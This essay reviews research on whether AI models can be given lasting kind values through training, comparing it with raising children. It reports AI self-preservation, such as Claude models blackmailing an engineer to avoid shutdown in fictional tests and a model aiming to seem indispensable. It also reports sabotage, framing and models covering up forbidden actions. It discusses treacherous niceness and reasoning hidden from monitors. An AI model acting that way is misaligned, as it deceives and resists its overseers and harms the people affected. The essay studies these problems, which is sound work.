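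Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work full time on the dangers of advanced AI, criticized the idea of raising a machine to be kind in *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008). The title refers to a science-fiction show in which a captain pries off the lever that lets an alien ship pass through asteroids and takes it to his own ship, which can then do the same. A real lever does nothing without the machinery it controls, and Yudkowsky argued that parents' love likewise depends on machinery already in the child to have its effect.

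He borrowed the reasoning from evolutionary biology. An animal that grows a thick coat in response to cold needs more genetic machinery than one that has a thick coat all year, because it must also sense the cold and connect that signal to the growth of fur. Similarly, children tend to return kindness for kindness because natural selection built that response into them over millions of years. A machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible will still have that goal after being raised by loving parents.

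Yudkowsky also pointed out that children do more than copy the adults around them. Children who grow up among adults speaking a makeshift mixture of languages turn it into a language with a full grammar. But Soviet schools and posters failed to produce selfless workers, because no known upbringing makes people that selfless. He concluded that anyone who can design a machine to become kind when its parents are kind could more easily design one that is kind however it is raised.

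This is McCarthy's argument about inborn structure, applied to kindness instead of solid objects. It is convincing that an upbringing needs some existing structure to act on, but less convincing about where that structure must come from, because Yudkowsky imagined programmers writing each emotional response "line by line", whereas today's networks get most of their responses from data.

### Social drives

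Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, gives a more detailed version. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is concerned with future machines that learn the way he thinks brains do. In his account, one part of the brain, which includes the cortex, learns from experience. Another, made up of the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies innate drives, which act like the reward in reinforcement learning. Pain is bad, food is good when you are hungry, and some circuits make other people's feelings matter to you. His simplified formula is

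appropriate social instincts + appropriate life experience = a machine with kind goals

A kind upbringing isn't enough without the right innate dispositions. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth with love and firm boundaries, and some of these animals have still severed people's limbs.

*Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a learner with no social drives watching a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. The learner finds out that queuing leads to ice cream and that Ahmed wants some. It may learn to queue if it likes ice cream too, but it doesn't come to care whether Ahmed is sad, or whether other people think it rude to push in. It could understand kindness perfectly and use that understanding to manipulate people.

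Byrnes also doubts that a good childhood would have lasting effects by itself. Parents can shape a child who lives with them, but the child may behave very differently after years in a distant city. A machine that keeps learning would likewise settle into whatever behavior suits its drives and surroundings. He still gives childhood some weight, because people from different cultures grow up with different ideas of a good life, and because a machine might take irreversible actions or rewrite its own code while it still held its childhood values.

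So Byrnes would start by working out how human social instincts function, and then build an improved version into the machine, with compassion but without the pleasure people take in others' misfortune. Others had proposed raising a machine in a human family after that step. Byrnes thinks this would probably work but be slow. At 1,000 times human speed, a machine could go through 20 years of experience in about a week. If it also needed 3,000 hours of live conversation, a single copy would have to talk day and night for more than four months. He suggests the machine might learn mostly by watching people, since videos can be sped up.

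Byrnes acknowledges that nobody knows how to write the code for these instincts. His comparison with animals is also imperfect, because a wolf has drives to hunt and dominate that compete with its upbringing, and an untrained network has no such drives. It does have a training objective, which for a language model is to predict what people write.

### What a model gets from human text

The best reply from supporters of a kind upbringing is that evolved social instincts show throughout human writing, in which people return favours, forgive friends and feel ashamed of lying. A model that predicts such text well has to predict those responses too, so it may have acquired a working copy of those instincts without anybody designing it.

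Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), at Anthropic, develop this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate a huge range of characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Training the model on an answer makes it more like a character who would give that answer. This explains why models trained to put unrequested security holes into code also start to talk about harming people. The same training doesn't have this effect if the users in the training examples ask for insecure code, since writing it is then no sign of malice.

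There is also evidence inside the networks that the Assistant inherits traits from human characters. The patterns of activity that represent flattery or secrecy in those characters appear in the Assistant too, and researchers can make it flatter or keep secrets by strengthening the corresponding pattern. A Claude model that ran a vending business even told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer.

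Byrnes accepts much of this for current models. He points out that pretraining on words people wrote makes a model directly more likely to write those words, whereas people copy others only when they want to.

This reply explains model raising better than the comparison with childhood does. Whoever writes a scripted childhood decides both what the kind grandfather says and how the grandchild responds. If the grandchild repaid him with cruelty on every page, the model would learn to be cruel. The model learns from the grandchild's response, so the grandfather's kindness works only because a kind response follows it. Yudkowsky insisted that somebody must deliberately put the link between treatment and response into the machine, and a rewritten corpus does this through prose instead of code.

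Human text also contains revenge, sulking and betrayal. Yudkowsky thought nobody would bother to program a sullen teenager, but a model trained on the internet learns to act like one without anyone programming it. It also learns from fiction about robots. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips".

### What the reply needs

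The reply succeeds only if the kind character actually controls the model. Marks and colleagues describe two extremes. In one, the network is like an alien that plays the Assistant for reasons of its own. In the other, it is like a computer's operating system, which runs the Assistant as a program and has no goals of its own. They don't know how close current models are to either. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, from If Anyone Builds It, takes a position near the first and calls the human-like behaviour a mask. It argues that good predictors rarely copy in detail the thing they predict, and that predicting something doesn't normally turn the predictor into it. The warning is fair, but the shared patterns of activity suggest that at least some of the human-like traits help produce the model's behaviour.

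Kindness would also have to carry over to situations that no human writer has been in. Plenty of text describes how a decent person treats a colleague, but almost none describes how to treat people when you think a thousand times faster than they do and can copy yourself. There are human examples of unchecked power, but they are not encouraging.

Most of all, the kindness would have to survive training for other goals. *Foom & Doom 2* divides a model's behaviour into niceness that lasts, niceness that ends when betrayal would benefit the model, and everything else. In an invented example, the shares after pretraining are 60%, 1% and 39%. Training on human approval removes the rude and incoherent remainder, leaving about 98.4% and 1.6%. The model seems much nicer, but the ratio of lasting to treacherous niceness is still 60 to 1, because the people who judge its answers can't tell the two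 apart. If reinforcement learning on difficult tasks then rewards success by any means, and each round makes the treacherous kind 1.5 times as common relative to the lasting kind, the ratio is close to 1 to 1 after ten rounds.

No one has measured these shares, and Byrnes calls his own version an oversimplified sketch. He bases it partly on reports that models trained heavily on checkable tasks lie and cheat more than their predecessors. He trusted earlier models because nearly all of their ability came from pretraining. In a rough illustration, he puts a model's chance of writing a difficult proof at 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after pretraining and 30% after all the reinforcement learning. Pretraining then accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten by which the chance increases. Byrnes warns that this might change as reinforcement learning grows, and models that prove what no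 person had proved are evidence that reinforcement learning can add a great deal. An optimist could answer that a model that starts out with human-like goals may keep them as it becomes more capable. Whether it does depends on what the later training rewards, so finding out will take experiments on when and how models learn values.

### Can anyone measure moral growth?

Some researchers have tried to measure a model's moral development with a scale made for people. The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg began building it in the 1950s, by telling boys stories about moral conflicts and asking what the hero should do and why. In the best-known story, Heinz's wife is dying and he can't afford the only drug that might save her. Should he steal it? The score depends on the reasons, so people can answer yes or no at any stage. These invented answers all favour stealing:

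| Stage | What matters most | A reason to steal the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding punishment | He'll be in trouble if he lets her die. |
| 2 | Self-interest | He needs her at home. |
| 3 | Other people's expectations | A good husband would do it. |
| 4 | Rules and duties | He vowed to look after her, though he must accept the penalty. |
| 5 | Rights and fair agreements | Her right to live outweighs a right to property. |
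| 6 | Universal principles | He should do the same for a stranger. |

Endo (2025), in *Developmental Support Approach to AI's Autonomous Growth*, used the scale to train GPT-4o. The model answered a dilemma, read a description of the six stages, judged its own answer, and then wrote a new one as if it had reached a higher stage. Endo fine-tuned it on the improved answers, then trained it further to prefer them to the originals. Afterwards, its answers reached Stage 6. A language model scored the answers and developmental psychologists reviewed the results, but Endo doesn't report how many dilemmas the test included.

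GPT-4o produced the training data, so it could already write the higher-stage answers, and the training mainly changed which answers it gave by default. The training was also direct practice for the test. Endo's other result is more interesting because it involves a different kind of problem. When told to protect its own existence by any means, the original model suggested covertly controlling information, while the trained model proposed cooperating with people and sharing knowledge. Yet the trained model also aimed to make its existence seem "natural and indispensable", which is still a strategy for not being switched off.

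Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* that high scores are easy for language models to get. They gave six dilemmas to 13 models and had language models score more than 600 answers. Of these answers, 86% were at Stages 5 and 6, and 10% were at Stage 4. Among typical adults, about 20% are at Stages 5 and 6, and about half are at Stage 4. GPT-4o averaged 5.22 without Endo's training. Model size made only a small difference, and asking a model to answer as a moral philosopher didn't change the scores significantly.

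Kasat and colleagues think post-training teaches models to talk like mature moral reasoners without the development that such talk reflects in people, which they call "moral ventriloquism". Their main evidence is that some models gave high-stage reasons for choices that fit a lower stage better. But Kohlberg's method scores reasons, and assigning a stage to a choice alone is much more questionable. They also treat similar scores on all six dilemmas as a sign of rigid thinking, although two answers can both be at Stage 5 and have nothing else in common.

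The study also cannot show that the models never developed, because it compares finished models of different sizes. To look for developmental stages, researchers would have to test one model repeatedly during training.

Kasat and colleagues admit that their argument may be circular, since people who rate models' answers tend to reward the same talk of rights and principles that earns a high Kohlberg stage. As a partial check, they point to a programming model that had less training on such ratings and used a plainer moral vocabulary. But it averaged 5.33, above the 5.00 of a general model of about the same size from the same company. The study makes a good case that Kohlberg scores reveal little about a model's character, but it doesn't establish that models give these answers without any moral reasoning.

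They propose a better test, made of dilemmas in which the most impressive-sounding answer supports the wrong action. Even that test would leave out part of what people mean by kindness, because someone can reason flawlessly about Heinz's rights and duties without ever asking how his wife is feeling. Downes notes that criticism of Kohlberg's model led Carol Gilligan to develop an ethics based on care and relationships.

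## Do values hold better when they are taught early?

A language model keeps refusing harmful requests more reliably if its pretraining text already contained lessons in good conduct, but it is much less clear that the early start is the reason. The experiments vary four things, often several at once: when the lessons begin, how many there are, whether they give reasons, and whether the model also encounters bad examples. The evidence is strongest for giving reasons and weakest for timing. None of the experiments tests model raising in full, with its single narrator and scripted childhood. Most measure how often a model goes along with harmful requests or picks the worse of two actions, which is only a small part of what a parent would mean by good values.

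### Marking good and bad sentences

Until 2023, researchers nearly always waited until after pretraining to teach a model to respect human preferences. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested whether it would be better to begin at the start of pretraining. They used small models, with 124 million weights, and trained them on 3.3 billion tokens of text. A program scored each sentence of that text, for example by how likely people were to find it offensive.

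The most successful of their five methods put a marker meaning roughly "good" or "bad" in front of every sentence. The model trained on both kinds, and the researchers then gave it the "good" marker when they wanted it to write. If 3% of the sentences in the training text are insults, an ordinary model learns to produce insults about 3% of the time. A model trained with markers learns that insults follow "bad" and almost never follow "good", so it can learn from the offensive sentences without imitating them.

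This method cut the average offensiveness of the models' writing from 0.0141 to 0.0011, on a scale where 1 means certainly offensive. Simply removing the worst documents also worked well, but in two of the three tasks it considerably reduced the models' general ability.

To test whether starting early mattered, the team trained other models on the same text in the same order, but added the markers only for the last half or the last tenth. One task was to avoid printing personal information such as names and addresses. The models with markers throughout produced about 1.3 such items per 1,000 characters, compared with 1.8 for those that got markers from halfway and 2.3 for those that got them near the end. The early start also helped when another language model searched for prompts that would make the models leak personal information. The early model needed ten rounds of searching to become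 as leaky as the late one was after a single round. But the leaks kept increasing with every round, so the early model was still not safe.

These results don't isolate timing, because a model that gets markers from the halfway point also gets only half as many. Korbak and colleagues link the benefit to the quantity of feedback. A model with markers in only the first half would have helped to separate timing from quantity. Early markers also helped with the third task, following a style guide for Python code, so the method seems to instil any habit that a program can score, whether or not it relates to values.

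### Rewriting the harmful part of the web

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rewrote harmful text, which markers leave unchanged. They scored web documents from 0 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful), and a language model rewrote those that scored 1 to 3 to explain what was wrong or dangerous about their contents. One page showed a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota. In the new version, a child asks a parent about the picture, and the parent explains what happened and why it was terrible. This is close to what supporters of model raising want, since the text now contains a decent person's reaction as well as the facts.

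The team turned the worst documents, those scoring 4 or 5, into conversations in which one person asks for something harmful and the other politely refuses and explains why. They then rewrote these conversations as articles with a moral lesson, which they called moral education.

They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different combinations of this material. Every model then went through the same kind of post-training, which included examples of refusals, and afterwards they all refused nearly every harmful request. The differences appeared when the team fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety. The table shows how often the models then went along with harmful requests:

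| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the harmless documents | 43.8% |
| Harmless and rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

This is good evidence that post-training alone gives fragile results and that the right pretraining text makes them last longer. It is weaker evidence about which kind of lesson works, because each of the last three models got everything the previous one had plus new material. Maini and colleagues credit moral education with the largest gain, but their figures show that it lowered the rate by 5.1 points, while the refusals lowered it by 8.5.

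They also scattered a warning marker through harmful documents during pretraining, so that the model learned to predict it near harmful text. When the model writes an answer, the program keeps several possible continuations and calculates how likely the model is to produce the marker after each one. It discards the half with the highest probabilities and keeps the most fluent of the rest. If four continuations have probabilities of 0.40, 0.22, 0.05 and 0.01, the program discards the first two.

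With this safety-aware way of generating text, the full recipe lowered the rate after mathematics training to 8.4%. The rate was about 30% for a model trained on ordinary text and given the marker only in post-training. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of learning the marker early, because the first model also seems to have been trained on the rewritten documents, refusals and moral education.

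Maini and colleagues mixed the harmless text, the rewritten text and the refusals together from the first token of training. They compare this method to the way children learn about violence and injustice, first in a protected setting and later with guidance from adults, but the models' training had no such stages.

### Harmless text first

The same research group next tested when to introduce safety material, in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). They again used models with 1.7 billion weights and trained each on 600 billion tokens. One model got the safety material (the rewritten documents, refusals and moral education) from the start. Others trained only on harmless text until the team added the safety material after 20% or 60% of the run. The last model trained only on harmless text for the whole run. The team repeated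 the comparison with and without warning markers.

There were reasonable arguments for both early and late starts. Further training might easily remove lessons taught late, but lessons taught too early might be wasted on a model that hadn't yet learned how sentences work. Sorting training text by difficulty had made only a small difference to models' abilities, but this didn't show how much the order of training would affect their conduct.

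The team tested the models after pretraining, after post-training, and again after fine-tuning on mathematics problems. In ordinary use, where the program picks each token at random from the ten most likely, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest after pretraining. The model that had seen only harmless text was the least safe. The models that started at 20% or 60% were still the safest after post-training.

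With safety-aware generation, starting at 0% was best at all three points. Sam and colleagues suggest that this method depends on a strong link between the warning marker and harmful text, and that a model needs all of pretraining to build it. To check, they trained a simple classifier to tell harmful documents from harmless ones using only the activity inside each model. It did best on models that had trained with the markers from the beginning, but these models were not the safest in ordinary use.

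The team also ran automated attacks that tailor extra text to each model until it complies. Under these attacks, the result for safety-aware generation changed. Models that started at 20% or 60% resisted much better than those that started at 0% or never started. In ordinary use, the starting point made no noticeable difference to how well the attacks worked. The best time to start therefore depended on the test, even for a single way of generating text.

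The results after fine-tuning on mathematics matter most for judging whether early lessons last, but Sam and colleagues describe their findings for ordinary use in three different ways. In the summary, they recommend starting the lessons after 20% to 60% of training and write that the benefit is clearest after such fine-tuning. In the graph's caption, they favour a start at 0% or 20%, and in the main text they name roughly 20%. They plot the rates without giving the numbers. Only the 20% start appears in all three versions, so the study offers some support for a short harmless phase before the lessons begin, but not for waiting until 60%.

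### Timing or amount?

A model that starts on safety material earlier also gets more of it. The second column of this table shows how much of the training run remained when the material was added, and the other two show scores on ability tests.

| Start of the safety material | Tokens left in the run | Average ability | Trivia questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 600 billion | 37.2% | 12.7% |
| 20% | 480 billion | 36.7% | 10.0% |
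| 60% | 240 billion | 35.6% | 5.8% |
| Never | 0 | 36.1% | 6.0% |

Sam and colleagues acknowledge the problem and reply that the models did not get steadily safer as the amount of material increased. This rules out the simplest alternative, that more material is always better, but an intermediate amount could still be best and timing could have no effect of its own.

A fair test would give every model the same lessons, say five billion tokens, vary only when in training they appear, and train several models for each start time. That would take a lot of compute, since each of these runs occupied 32 high-end chips for about a week. The ranges for the safety tests appear to come from sampling each model's answers five times, so they don't measure how much the results would change if the team repeated the pretraining.

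Starting early had no obvious downside. The models that started at 0% did best on the ability tests, and by a wide margin on trivia, perhaps because the rewritten documents kept facts that harmless text alone left out. In ordinary use, the models that started at 0% or 20% were slightly more willing to help with harmless requests.

### What models read about machines

The lessons so far were about what people should and shouldn't do. Models are also trained on a great deal of text about AI, including novels with murderous computers and research papers on how a machine might deceive its makers. This text may teach a model how the Assistant, the character it plays after post-training, is supposed to behave.

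Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this with models of 6.9 billion weights trained on 550 billion tokens of text. One model got ordinary text. A second got text filtered to remove most discussion of AI, which affected about 9% of the documents. Two more got ordinary text plus extra documents, about 1% of the total, written by other language models. These documents showed AIs in difficult situations, behaving badly in one model's set and well in the other's.

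The test has 4,174 questions with two possible actions each. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. For about two thirds of the questions, the team had generated thousands of documents about similar situations. It held back the rest to see whether the models would apply what they had learned to them. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action before post-training.

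| Text about AI | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra bad examples | 51% | 40% |
| Extra good examples | 9% | 6% |

A model that picked at random would choose the bad action half the time, so the model with ordinary text was closer to having no preference than to being malicious. The bad examples only brought it to the level of chance, while the good examples had a far larger effect. The good examples worked equally well on the questions without matching documents, so the model hadn't just memorised the right answers to the test.

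All four models then went through the same post-training. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. That is a large difference to remain after more than two million example conversations. However, the post-training data mostly covered misuse by people and included little about machines that deceive or seek power. The post-training also did not include reinforcement learning on difficult tasks, which might change a model's conduct more.

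Tice and colleagues found that good examples did not prevent the broad hostility that fine-tuning on something narrow, such as insecure code, can cause. Models trained on good examples also scored two to four points lower on average in tests of ability. The models were tested on choosing between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well through a long task in which the bad option comes up without warning.

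### Reasons instead of drills

In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) blame a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted mostly of conversations. When a test gave the model an email account and a goal, it treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and did what AIs in such stories tend to do. It misbehaved even more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its better habits were partly tied to the Claude character.

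The team first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI facing similar temptations and resisting them. Its average rate of misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%.

The team then produced new examples by giving the model extra instructions while it wrote its answers, such as to be open about its reasoning and to oppose deception. They deleted these instructions before training. The AI in the new examples still resisted the temptation, but it now explained why. Training on these examples brought the rate down to about 3%, and training on nearly three times as many brought it down to about 1%.

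In a third set of examples, the user has the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, for example on a copyright dispute about AI-generated work. Training on three million tokens of this advice had about the same effect as 85 million tokens of examples in which the AI resists a temptation and explains why. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour, so it seems to have learned something more general.

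The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. When the team skipped this step, the rate of misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%.

This is the strongest evidence that explanation matters, because the first two sets had similar situations and the AI always did the right thing in both. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the extra instructions also included respecting rules and leaving important decisions to people, so the new examples may have contained more caution as well as more reasons.

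Training a model on situations like those in its tests can also hide a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on temptations like those in the tests, and it almost never resorted to blackmail when tested. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such temptations. Other differences between the two models may have contributed to this gap.

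Kutasov and colleagues also taught values after pretraining but before the model learned to hold conversations, using fiction and documents about the constitution. Together, these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories described what an AI character was thinking as it made a decision, set a boundary or stayed calm in a difficult conversation, and none was written with blackmail in mind. The researchers don't know whether the characters' mental health matters or whether any stories about kind AIs would work as well.

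The benefit of the documents lasted through reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude model. But this training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. A harder test would be to reward success by any means and see whether the values survive. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

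### Telling the four apart

The Claude experiments count against the idea that values have to come first, since all the teaching took place after ordinary pretraining. Tice and colleagues compared early and late lessons more directly. One model got 5.5 billion tokens of good examples spread over the whole run, and another got 0.5 billion, all within the last billion tokens before post-training. After post-training, the first model chose the bad action 13.2% of the time and the second 15.2%.

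The first model started earlier and saw eleven times as many examples, but scored only two points better after post-training. Before post-training, late examples had the larger effect. Unless too many examples do harm, neither the earlier start nor the extra examples can have added much here. The late model may have benefited from seeing its examples last, and if so, that benefit could fade with longer post-training.

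More lessons sometimes help, as the larger set of reasoned refusals did for Claude. But the small set of advice worked as well as a set 28 times its size, so some kinds of lessons can help much more per token than others.

The evidence on bad examples looks contradictory. Removing offensive documents made the 2023 models write less offensive text, and removing discussion of AI made the models of Tice and colleagues choose better actions. Yet models trained only on harmless documents complied with more harmful requests than models trained on ordinary text. This is probably because models learn different things from these texts. A model has to recognize a harmful request before it can refuse one, whereas a story about a treacherous AI gives the model an example of how a character like the one it plays behaves.

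In both cases, the models did better when their training data paired bad behaviour with a good response to it. The rewritten web pages explained what was wrong, and in many of the documents about well-behaved AIs, the AI considers the bad action before rejecting it. The benefit of raw bad examples is much less certain, because it was five points in the mathematics test, and two separately pretrained models might differ by that much by chance.

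### Lessons that stay narrow

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less hopeful in December 2026, seven months after the Claude experiments came out. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update mentions AI systems, including Claude, that attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

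Anthropic had used the methods of Kutasov and colleagues in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so those methods evidently don't prevent all such behaviour. This doesn't contradict the May results, which showed large improvements on a few fictional scenarios and on a broader but still limited audit. A model can improve greatly on these tests and still behave badly in a situation they don't cover.

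It may also become harder to tell whether a model has learned the reasons it gives. In the Claude experiments, the model wrote these reasons for the user, with its private reasoning switched off. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If a model writes out less of its thinking, a well-argued refusal will reveal less about what it would do elsewhere. The team is therefore working on monitors that read a model's internal activity directly.
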